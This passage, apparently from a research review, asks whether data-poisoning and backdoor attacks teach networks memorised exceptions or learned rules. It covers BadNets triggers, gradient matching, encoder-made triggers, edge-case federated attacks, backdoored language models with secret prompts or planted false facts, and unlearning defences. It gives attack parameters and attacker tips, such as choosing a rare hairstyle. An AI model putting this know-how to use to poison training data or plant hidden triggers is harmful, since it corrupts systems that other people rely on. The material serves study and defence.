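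Other experiments on single targets give mixed evidence about how early in training the effect appears. In Yang and colleagues' tests, gradient matching succeeded more often after longer training, so the effect on the target can take a long time to build up. But in Shafahi and colleagues' dog-and-fish experiment, the decision boundary turned mostly during the first pass through the training data. Most of the network was frozen in that experiment, so an exception can form early if the network has little else to learn.

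Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how the two attacks develop during training with the same network, data and number of poisons. One curve would track the label the network gives the target during training on gradient-matching poisons, and the other would track the success rate on stamped test images during training on backdoor poisons. Without that comparison, there is for now reasonably good evidence that triggers are learned early, but not that targeted attacks take effect late.

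### Forgetting a few poisons

Unlearning methods try to make a trained network behave as if it had been trained without some of its examples, without retraining it. They can be used to remove the influence of a few stamped images and check whether the others still have an effect. If all the stamped images work through one rule, this should disable the trigger altogether, but if each is a separate exception, the others should remain intact.

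Li, Koren and colleagues' results on BadNets fit a rule very well. Their algorithm identified 500 of the 5,000 stamped images in the training data. When they deleted these 500 and trained a new network on the rest, the trigger still worked on 100% of test images, because the other 4,500 stamped images were still in the training data. When they instead kept the trained network and raised its loss on the same 500 images, the trigger's success rate fell to 3%, and accuracy on clean images did not fall. In a harder test, half of the training set, or 25,000 images, carried the trigger. Raising the loss on 500 of them cut the success rate from 100% to 5%, though accuracy on clean images fell by about five percentage points.

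Goel and colleagues (2024) found the same contrast in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. After an attacker had manipulated 1% of the training data, deleting 80% of the manipulated images and retraining was not enough to undo the harm. But an unlearning method called selective synaptic dampening removed a BadNets trigger when given only 10% of the stamped images. The method finds weights that matter much more for the images to be forgotten than for the rest of the training data, and shrinks them. It can work from a tenth of the poisoned images only if the rest depend on the same weights. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) developed a version for cases where only some of the poisoned images are known, which reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.7% to 1.4%.

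Targeted poisoning has proved harder to remove, at least in one study. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods against gradient matching on CIFAR-10. They gave the methods all 750 poisons and up to a tenth of the computation used in the original training. Most of the methods preserved the network's accuracy but left the target misclassified. Raising the loss on the poisons, which had worked well on BadNets, removed some of the effect but lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Selective synaptic dampening failed too.

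The unlearning methods also failed on a backdoor that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested. This backdoor was in a GPT-2 language model that judged whether film reviews were positive. The trigger was the word "Disney", and the attacker had flipped the labels of all 355 training reviews that contained it. Since they tested targeted poisoning only on pictures and the trigger only on text, their experiments can't show whether one attack is harder to unlearn than the other.

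They suggest two reasons for the failures. Poisons may move the weights further than the same number of ordinary examples would, so undoing the change takes more computation than the methods are given. Poisons may also move the weights in directions that clean data don't affect, so further training on clean data doesn't tend to move them back. Experiments on linear models, some built on features from a trained network, supported both ideas. The second idea resembles the empty corner pixel in Manoj and Blum's theory of spare capacity, and it should apply to triggers too.

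Clean training is a slow way to remove a trigger. Li, Koren and colleagues filtered out the 20% of training images they most suspected and trained all layers of a BadNets network further on the rest, but the trigger still worked 99% of the time. When they trained a new network on the same filtered data, the trigger worked 11% of the time, about the level of chance. Souly and colleagues kept training their language-switching model on clean text, and its backdoor faded only gradually. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poisons into the training data, even though the backdoor had initially worked almost perfectly with every mixture. Resistance to clean training therefore doesn't distinguish a trigger from an exception.

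### Both attacks on one network

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) compare the attacks under the same conditions in *Δ-Influence*. They poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images with gradient matching, a BadNets patch, or a frequency trigger, which is a faint pattern spread over the whole image. They used the same network design, a ResNet-18, in each case.

Their defence starts from a single test image that the network has misclassified. It estimates how much each training image contributed to the wrong answer. It then gives the test image a random label, blurs, rotates or recolours it, and estimates the contributions again. If a training image's contribution falls sharply under nearly all of these changes, the defence flags it. Li, Li and colleagues then retrained the network without the flagged images, which brought the success rate below 5% for all three attacks. The flagged sets were very different, however:

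| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Share of the poisons that the defence flagged | Share of flagged images that were poisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient matching | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| BadNets patch | 99.1% | 17.6% |
| Frequency trigger | 100% | 13.3% |

For gradient matching, the defence found only about 97 of the 500 poisons, but removing the images it flagged stopped the attack. When Li, Li and colleagues kept those 97 and removed the other 403, the attack succeeded every time. They conclude that only a few of the poisons are responsible for the attack's success, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' tests. By contrast, Li, Li and colleagues report that the frequency trigger keeps working unless nearly all of its poisons are removed, and that the BadNets patch falls between the two.

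We'd expect this difference between an exception and a rule. Stamped images are interchangeable, so the model can learn the trigger from whichever ones remain. Each gradient-matching poison pushes the weights in its own direction, and the attack fails without the few that push hardest towards the wrong answer.

But the experiment did not isolate the effect of removing the 97 poisons. If they made up 3.3% of the flagged images, the defence must have flagged about 2,900 images, so Li, Li and colleagues also removed some 2,800 clean ones. When they removed the other 403 poisons, they removed no clean images. The defence had flagged the 2,800 clean images because they seemed to support the wrong answer, so removing them may have helped to restore the right one. Removing only the 97 poisons in one test and only the 2,800 clean images in another would show which removal mattered.

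How the images to delete are chosen also matters. In Geiping and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the attack on a single target survived the random deletion of half the training data, including poisons. Li, Li and colleagues cite a similar result for BadNets, which survived the random removal of half its poisons. The two attacks therefore look alike under random deletion, and look different only when a method picks out the poisons that contribute most.

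Unlearning results also differ between studies. When Li, Li and colleagues gave their flagged images to several unlearning methods, continuing to train on the remaining data worked about as well as retraining from scratch. Selective synaptic dampening also removed the poisoning, but it lowered accuracy considerably. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that selective synaptic dampening and a version of continued training that updated only the last three layers both failed on gradient matching. They also limited the computation and asked the methods to forget only true poisons, whereas the images flagged by Li, Li and colleagues were mostly clean. The results for this one attack are too inconsistent to support the conclusion that exceptions are harder to unlearn than rules.

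*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) comes closer to the design needed. It orders corrupted data by regularity, from images with random wrong labels, which have nothing in common, to images swapped between two classes, to images with a trigger. It tests all three on the same networks and datasets, and the unlearning method is given between 10% and 100% of the corrupted images. But the randomly mislabelled images are themselves in the training data, so they represent the simplest kind of exception, not targeted poisoning, where the target never appears in the training data.

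The BadNets experiment would be easy to repeat with gradient matching by giving an unlearning method a random tenth of the poisons and checking whether the target returns to its own class. If the poisons have taught the network something in common, unlearning a tenth of them should be enough to undo it. If each poison has a small, separate effect, unlearning a tenth should leave most of the exception in place.

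## Attacks that fall between one input and any input

Many attacks fall between the extremes of the grey cat and the white square. An attacker may want a network to misidentify one person's face on any camera, or to mislabel all of one airline's planes. Researchers call most of these attacks backdoors, but we can't tell from the name whether the network has memorized exceptions or learned a rule.

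To place an attack, we can ask which inputs it covers, whether it works on members of that set that the attacker didn't use in making the poisons, and whether the members share a property that explains their new label. Depending on the answers, the network has learned one of the following:

- a list, if the attack works only on particular inputs and nothing they share predicts the label;
- a neighbourhood, if it also works on unseen inputs, but only on those close to what the attacker chose;
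- a rule, if it works on unseen inputs that may have nothing in common apart from one property, such as a white square.

Closeness here must be measured in the feature space of a network that hasn't trained on the poisons, because poisoned training can itself bring inputs together, as it did with the stamped images in Carlini and Terzis' attack on CLIP. A clean network computes very different features for a stamped frog and a stamped truck, but nearly the same features for two slightly noisy copies of one face.

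| Attack | Inputs it covers | Works on unseen members? | Property that explains the set | What the network learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One face as the key | Near-copies of one photograph | Yes | Closeness to that photograph | Neighbourhood |
| A pattern or pair of glasses as the key | Any face with the pattern | Yes | The pattern | Rule |
| Watermark | 100 unrelated pictures | No, by design | None | List |
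| Cluster of similar images | Images in one region of feature space | Yes, up to about three quarters of them | Closeness in feature space | Neighbourhood |
| Subgroup defined by age and race | Photographs of people in the subgroup | Yes, but fewer of them | Age and race | Unclear |
| Rare natural inputs | For example, one airline's planes | Probably | Perhaps the airline's colours | Unclear |
| A different hidden pattern in every image | Any image that one encoder has marked | Yes | The encoder's mark | Rule |
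| Hairstyle or painting style | Any image edited to have it | Yes | The hairstyle or style | Rule |
| Secret prompt | One string of random tokens | Unknown for near variants | None known | An exception of unknown size |

### One face or one pair of glasses

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied a narrow and a broad attack on the same face-recognition network. Their attacker chooses a key k and a procedure that turns the key into a set of inputs. The attack succeeds if the network gives the attacker's label to new inputs from that set, so a held-out test is part of the definition.

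In the narrow attack, the key is one photograph of a face. The set contains every image of the form

k + δ, where each pixel value of δ is between −5 and 5

The changes are so small that a person can't tell the copies apart. The attacker adds five of these noisy copies to the training data under somebody else's name, alongside about 600,000 photographs of 1,283 people. Chen and colleagues then tested the network on the key itself and on 20 new noisy copies, and repeated the experiment ten times. The network gave the attacker's label every time, with close to 100% confidence.

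The attack passes a held-out test, but an easy one, because leaving out one of the five poisons still leaves four nearly identical images, as with the ten copies of the mislabelled cat. Chen and colleagues correctly attribute the success to ordinary generalization, since the poisons and the test images come from the same distribution. But that distribution is so narrow that a network could pass by memorizing one photograph and treating its closest neighbours the same way.

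It is unclear how large the neighbourhood is. The attacker's stated aim was to make the network misidentify a person's photographs in general, but the test inputs varied only by noise. Overall accuracy is too coarse a measure to show whether the attack achieved this aim. The test set had ten photographs of each person, so misidentifying all ten of the victim's would have lowered accuracy by less than 0.08 percentage points, which is smaller than the variation between runs. The attacks on several views of one car suggest that the effect could spread to other photographs of the same face, but the many correctly labelled photographs of that person in the training data would make this less likely.

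In the broad attack, the key is a pattern, which the attacker blends into a face x just as Shafahi and colleagues blended the target into their base images:

αk + (1 − α)x

Chen and colleagues used a cartoon cat and a picture of random noise as patterns. When they added the noise pattern to 115 training images at strength α = 0.2, the attack worked on 2% of new faces with the pattern at α = 0.1, 54% at α = 0.2, and 97% at α = 0.5. The network also gave the attacker's label to the pattern alone. Both results are what we'd expect if the network had learned to detect the pattern.

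Glasses make a more practical key because an attacker can wear them. Chen and colleagues photographed five people from five angles, each wearing the same sunglasses and then the same reading glasses. They trained the network on four of the people and tested it on the fifth, whose face was not in the training data. For two of the five people, the sunglasses worked from every angle after the attacker had added 20 real photographs and 20 digitally edited ones. For the other three, the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200 poisons. The reading glasses worked less well, and a different pair of glasses never worked. So the network had learned a rule about a particular pair of glasses, but applied it more reliably to some faces than to others.

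The poison counts in the two attacks mostly fit the idea that a rule takes more examples than an exception. The single face needed five poisons, and digitally added purple sunglasses needed 57 to succeed about 90% of the time. But the difference nearly disappeared when Chen and colleagues attacked a second network by retraining only its last layer. The noise pattern then needed 11 poisons to work almost every time, while the cartoon cat needed 1,154 to reach 93%. The frozen features evidently made the noise pattern very easy to detect and the cartoon cat hard to detect. A low poison count therefore doesn't prove that a network has memorized an exception.

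### A list of a hundred pictures

A company that sells a neural network may want to prove that a copy is its own. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) proposed using a backdoor for this. The owner collects 100 abstract pictures, assigns each a random label, and trains the network on them alongside the ordinary data. Anyone who finds a network that gives all these labels can be fairly sure where it came from.

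The marked networks gave all 100 pictures their assigned labels and were about as accurate on ordinary test images as networks without the watermark. Unmarked networks did about as well as guessing, giving the assigned label to 7% of the pictures when trained on CIFAR-10 and to 1% when trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

Here we can calculate the memorization score without training any extra networks. Each label is random and independent of the rest of the training data, so a network trained without a given picture can match its label only by chance, on average one time in ten with ten classes or one time in a hundred with 100. A network trained with the picture gives the label every time. The average score is the difference between these two rates, which is 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on CIFAR-100.

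Adi and colleagues designed the watermark set to fail the held-out test, because an owner needs to be able to reveal some of the pictures as proof without giving away the labels of the rest. They therefore chose pictures and labels that were uncorrelated.

The random labels matter more than the odd pictures. The pictures are all abstract, while the ordinary training images are photographs. If the owner had labelled all 100 "automobile", the network could have learned to call any abstract picture an automobile, and would probably have given a left-out picture the same label. With random labels, knowing that a picture is abstract doesn't help predict its label.

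Adi and colleagues define a backdoor as a set of inputs together with a function that gives each of them a wrong label. Any set qualifies, so a backdoor is a targeted attack if the set contains only the grey cat, and a trigger backdoor if it contains every photograph with a white square. *Have You Stolen My Model?* (2018), a study of how to evade such watermarks, similarly defines a backdoor as "an instance or a set of instances" that receive a chosen label. Calling something a backdoor in this literature therefore does not indicate whether the model has learned a rule. Both papers explain backdoors by over-parameterization, so this usage fits the spare-capacity view.

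The watermark also shows that a list can be hard to remove. Adi and colleagues continued training their marked networks on clean data for as long as the original training had taken. They updated either the last layer alone or all the layers, with or without first resetting the output layer to random weights. Networks that had trained on the 100 pictures from the beginning kept roughly the same accuracy on them under all four procedures. Networks that had learned the pictures only after ordinary training were less robust, and one of the procedures removed much of the watermark on CIFAR-100. How long a backdoor survives further training therefore seems to depend more on when the network learned it than on whether it is a list or a rule.

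### Groups of ordinary inputs

An attacker can also target a natural group without marking its members in any way. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe the group by a filter F, a function that is 1 for members and 0 for everything else. They then measure two kinds of harm on test data:

- target damage: the rise in the error rate on inputs with F(x) = 1
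- collateral damage: the rise in the error rate on inputs with F(x) = 0

If the filter selects one input, this is targeted poisoning, and if it selects every input, the attacker is trying to ruin the whole model. In practice, the attack differs from targeted poisoning in that the attacker doesn't know in advance which members of the group will turn up. *Fragile Giants* (2024), a later study of the same kind of attack, describes the attacker as aiming at a distribution rather than at isolated points.

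To make the poisons, the attacker takes photographs of group members from a separate collection, gives them all the same wrong label, and adds them to the training data. Jagielski and colleagues chose the groups either by using existing annotations, such as the age and race of people in photographs, or by running the images through a trained network and sorting them into 100 clusters by their features.

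Clusters were easier to attack. In the worst case for a large network trained on CIFAR-10, adding 126 mislabelled images, as many as the cluster already had in the training data, raised the error rate on unseen members by 74 percentage points. The rise averaged 52 points over the ten worst-affected clusters out of 100, and for a typical cluster it would have been smaller. Accuracy on other images fell by only about 1.3 percentage points.

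The poisons in this attack are different photographs with no stamp, and the damage is measured on other images. This is a much harder test than one that uses 20 noisy copies of one face. The network has clearly learned something about the cluster as a whole.

But it is difficult to say what the members share apart from being close together. In tests on a smaller network, the average rise for the five worst clusters was 19 points when clusters were based on raw pixels and 33 points when they were based on the network's last layer. When the attacker formed the clusters with a different network from the victim's, the rise on the large network was only 15 to 16 points for most of them. The attack works best on groups that the victim's features already separate from everything else, whether or not a person would see them as a group. That makes "neighbourhood" a better description than "rule",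 although this neighbourhood is far larger than that of the single face.

Attacks on annotated groups are harder to classify as memorized exceptions or learned rules. Jagielski and colleagues trained a network to identify gender from photographs and attacked groups defined by age and race. Accuracy fell most, from 100% to 60%, for people aged 60 or over whom the dataset listed as Latino or Middle Eastern. It fell by the same 40 points at all three levels of poisoning, so the group probably had very few test photographs. The average drop was 19 points for the five worst-affected groups, compared with 34 for the five worst-affected clusters. The network's only information about age and race came from the pixels. It may have learned a weak rule about these properties, or it may have learned about a few small regions of feature space that contain many of the group's members. To tell which, we'd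 need to know whether the misclassified members were spread throughout the group or concentrated in parts of it.

Targeted attacks are also easier when the targets come from one cluster. Jagielski and colleagues used the gradient-matching method of Geiping and colleagues to attack 30 photographs at once with 500 poisons. The attack succeeded on 7% of the photographs when they were picked at random from one class, and on 13% when they all came from one cluster. In the best of 24 attempts, it succeeded on 95% of the clustered photographs, compared with 30% for random ones. We'd expect this if the gradients of similar targets have more in common. We can't tell from these results whether the attack reached other members of the cluster, because the attacker knew all 30 targets.

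Jagielski and colleagues prove a theorem that resembles the argument about the 20 rare breeds. If a learner decides the label of each of k groups from that group's examples alone, an attacker can change the resulting classifier more than half the time by adding at most n/k poisons to n training examples. With 25,000 examples and 100 groups, 250 poisons would be enough.

Real networks don't classify each group this independently of the others. Even with twice as many mislabelled examples as correct ones, no group's accuracy fell to zero. Some members must still have been classified correctly because of what they share with images outside the group. Larger networks were more vulnerable, and Jagielski and colleagues suggest that larger networks may learn boundaries more specific to each group.

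### Rare but natural inputs

The fewer correct examples a group has in the training data, the less there is to counteract the poison. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) studied the extreme case, attacking inputs that the training data barely contain. They call these edge cases and define them as inputs whose probability under the data distribution is at most some small number p.

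The setting is federated learning, in which many users train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the results. An attacker who controls a few users can have them train on anything. In one experiment, the attacker collected photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which don't appear in CIFAR-10, and labelled them "truck". In another, the attacker labelled handwritten 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s. In a third, the attacker took tweets that praised the film director Yorgos Lanthimos and labelled them "negative". The attacks worked when 0.5% to 1% of the users were malicious, and the attacker didn't have to alter the inputs at test time.

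Each of these sets has an obvious shared property, such as the airline's colours, so the network may have learned a narrow rule. The theory in the paper, however, describes a list. Take one layer of a network and write x for the activations that an example produces there. To install the backdoor, we need a change Δ to the next layer's weights such that

- Δx = 0 for every ordinary example, so that nothing changes there;
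- Δx equals whatever shift produces the wrong label, for every edge case.

If the activations of all these examples are linearly independent, this system of equations always has a solution. This is the same argument as Shafahi and colleagues' 1,801 equations with 2,048 unknowns. Linear independence requires the layer to have at least as many activations as there are examples, which is unusual for a large dataset. Since each edge case has its own equation, the attacker could give each one a different label, as in the watermark. The theorem therefore shows that a network can store such a set, but not how it will classify a Southwest plane outside the set.

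An experiment by Wang and colleagues offers indirect evidence about this. They gave some of the Southwest photographs to honest users, who labelled them correctly. The attack weakened as the honest users' share grew, though it was still fairly strong when they held half. If the network had stored each of the attacker's photographs separately, correct labels on other photographs of Southwest planes should have made little difference. Wang and colleagues say that honest training "erases" the backdoor, which makes sense only if training on some photographs of Southwest planes changes how the network labels others. However, the attacker had fewer photographs whenever the honest users had more, and that alone would weaken the attack.

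So the attack probably extends to new planes in the same colours, but it is unclear whether the network uses the colours or a more general resemblance. These planes may lie close together in a clean network's feature space. If they do, an attack that affects that neighbourhood would explain the results as well as a learned rule about colour would.

Defences against edge-case attacks face Feldman's problem of telling rare examples from mistakes. One defence, Krum, selects only the update most similar to the others. It never selected an update from a user who had Southwest photographs, whether that user was the attacker or an honest user with correct labels. Krum stopped the simplest form of the attack, but in a related test it left the network performing poorly on planes from another airline, which appeared only in one honest user's photographs.

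### A different pattern in every image

In the usual trigger backdoor, every stamped image has the same stamp, so the property that explains the attack is easy to see. Li, Li and colleagues (2020) removed this shared stamp in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*. Their attacker trains an encoder network to hide a short piece of text, such as the name of the attacker's class, in an image as faint noise, and a decoder network to read it back. The encoder adapts the noise to the image, so each image gets its own pattern. The attacker runs some of the training images through the encoder and gives them the attacker's label, then runs any image through the encoder at test time to trigger the backdoor.

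The network must have learned something that the encoder's outputs have in common, although the poisons look like a list of separate exceptions if we compare only their patterns, which are all different. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the attack worked on 99.5% of new images from a 200-class subset of ImageNet and on every new image from a set of celebrity faces. Each test image had a pattern that the network had never seen, so it can't have memorized pairs of images and patterns.

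Li and colleagues then tested whether a pattern made for one image works on another. They added the noise the encoder had produced for one test image to a different image, which they wanted the network to misclassify.

| Pattern added to a test image | ImageNet subset | Celebrity faces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Made for that image | 99.5% | 100% |
| Made for a different image | 23.3% | 98.1% |

A network that detected one fixed pattern would have done equally well in both rows. On ImageNet, the attack mostly depends on the match between the pattern and the picture under it. The 23% is still far above zero, the rate for a network without a backdoor, so part of the effect carries over. On faces, almost all of it does. Li and colleagues suggest this is because most facial features are similar. They also aligned and cropped the faces, so the encoder probably produced much the same noise each time.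 If so, the face experiment is close to a test of an ordinary trigger with one pattern.

The low figure on ImageNet shows only that the rule depends on more than the pattern. A rule can concern a relation between two things. Gu and colleagues, for example, trained a network to add one to whatever digit carried the stamp. Here the condition seems to be that the encoder has processed the image.

Further tests support this. Li and colleagues encoded 1,000 photographs from an unrelated dataset and 1,000 images of random noise, and the attack worked on at least 99.9% of both. The photographs are better evidence because a network that has learned to react to faint noise might give the attacker's label to any noisy image, marked or not. An encoder trained on faces also worked for attacks on ImageNet, and vice versa.

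The network also seems to implement this rule differently from a rule about a white square. Li and colleagues used a method meant to find backdoors to choose 20% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, then removed them. The attack's success rate fell sharply with a fixed square but stayed above 95% with the encoder's patterns. They suggest that a network can detect a simple stamp with a few neurons that do little else, while a more complicated trigger involves neurons that ordinary images use too. A defence that searches for one small pattern that sends every image to the same class also found the fixed square, but it found nothing meaningful for the encoder's patterns, as we should expect, because no such pattern exists for that attack.

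This kind of rule is harder to learn. Zhu, Li and colleagues compared the encoder's patterns with fixed versions, made by adding the noise from one encoded image to all the others. The fixed versions succeeded more often at every level of poisoning, by more than 30 percentage points when 1% of the training data was poisoned. They also proved that, in a simplified model of a neural network, a fixed pattern produces on average at least as much confidence in the attacker's label as varying patterns do.

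In Zhu, Li and colleagues' main comparison, the encoder attack succeeded less than 2% of the time with 400 poisoned ImageNet images and about 9% of the time with 320 poisoned faces. Li and colleagues had reported over 95% with about 2,000 poisoned images. Zhu, Li and colleagues used smaller images, which may explain some of the difference, but the results fit the idea that a network needs many varied examples to learn what the encoder's outputs share. With too few, it gives new marked images the attacker's label hardly more often than chance, rather than learning a weaker version of the attack that works on similar images.

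Their own attack uses a property that people can recognize. They edited photographs of one person to add a tall purple hairstyle and left the correct name on them. The trained network then gave that name to about 80% of photographs of other people with the same edit. On ImageNet, they redrew pictures in the style of an oil painting, and the attack worked on 59% to 66% of them. The changed pixels differ from picture to picture, as they do with the encoder, but "purple hair" is clearly one property. Like the hats that made networks more likely to predict "cat", it is an ordinary feature that happens to predict a label. Zhu, Li and colleagues advise attackers to choose a hairstyle that is rare in the data, because correctly labelled photographs of other people with the same hair would weaken the link. The link seems to have weakened in this way for the Southwest planes when honest users had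 photographs of them.

### A secret prompt, and how far it reaches

Bouaziz and colleagues used gradient matching to teach each of their language models several secret prompt-response pairs. The pairs are unrelated to one another, so they form a list, much like the watermark. It is still unclear how much text around each prompt also produces the response.

The secret prompt is a string of random tokens, so it has no meaning that a paraphrase could preserve. The nearest equivalent to paraphrasing it is to change, delete or reorder some of the tokens. None of the other prompts that Bouaziz and colleagues tried produced the secret response, but all of them were very different from the secret prompt. Two random strings of 256 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of about 49,000, have only one or two tokens in common on average. These results therefore can't show whether the exception requires all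 256 tokens or only the last ten.

Part of the secret prompt may be enough to trigger the attack. One of the poisoned texts repeats several tokens from the prompt, including its last two. If many of the poisons do this, the model may have learned to respond mainly to those tokens. The comparison with poisons that paired single tokens showed that links between single tokens don't fully explain the attack, but a model could still respond to a short phrase from the prompt. Replacing a growing share of the tokens, starting from either end, would show how much of the prompt can change before the attack fails.

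A false fact would be easier to test, because people can ask about a fact in many ways. Suppose an attacker plants the claim that a certain bridge opened in 1950, when it opened in 1980. If the model repeats the false date only after the exact wording in the poisoned documents, it has memorized a string of text. If it also gives 1950 when the question is reworded, the attack covers questions with the same meaning. If it says that the bridge is older than another one built in 1965, it is using the false date to answer a question that has little in common with the original claim, which would be closer to a rule even though the attacker planted only one fact. Planted associations can spread at least this far in some cases, as the one between 2027 and Israel did in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments.

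### Moving the property

The boundary between a neighbourhood and a rule depends on how we measure distance. Jagielski and colleagues define a subpopulation as a set of points that are close together "based on some distance function", which may be 0 for any two members of a group and 1 otherwise. Under such a function, the photographs with a white square also form a neighbourhood, so the distinction between neighbourhood and rule disappears. Measuring distance between a clean network's features avoids this problem, but different clean networks have different features, so a set can be compact in one and scattered in another.

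A more direct test is to move the suspected property between inputs. If the network has learned a rule, adding the property to an unrelated input should produce the attacker's label, and removing it from a member of the set should restore the right one. Trigger backdoors routinely pass the first half of this test, since the attack works by stamping the trigger on new photographs. Glasses, purple hair and the encoder's mark also pass it, so these are rules. The watermark has no property to move and is a list. The single face and the clusters are defined only by their position in feature space, so they are neighbourhoods, the first very small and the second fairly large.

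The unclear cases can be tested, but the results are missing. Somebody could use an image editor to paint a frog in Southwest's colours and one of the planes plain white, then see which of the two the network classifies as a truck. A frog would be better than a bus, which a clean network could easily misclassify as a truck already. For the groups defined by age and race, an editor could change a person's apparent age while leaving the rest of the face alone. The secret prompt needs to be tested with tokens replaced, because nobody yet knows which part of it matters.
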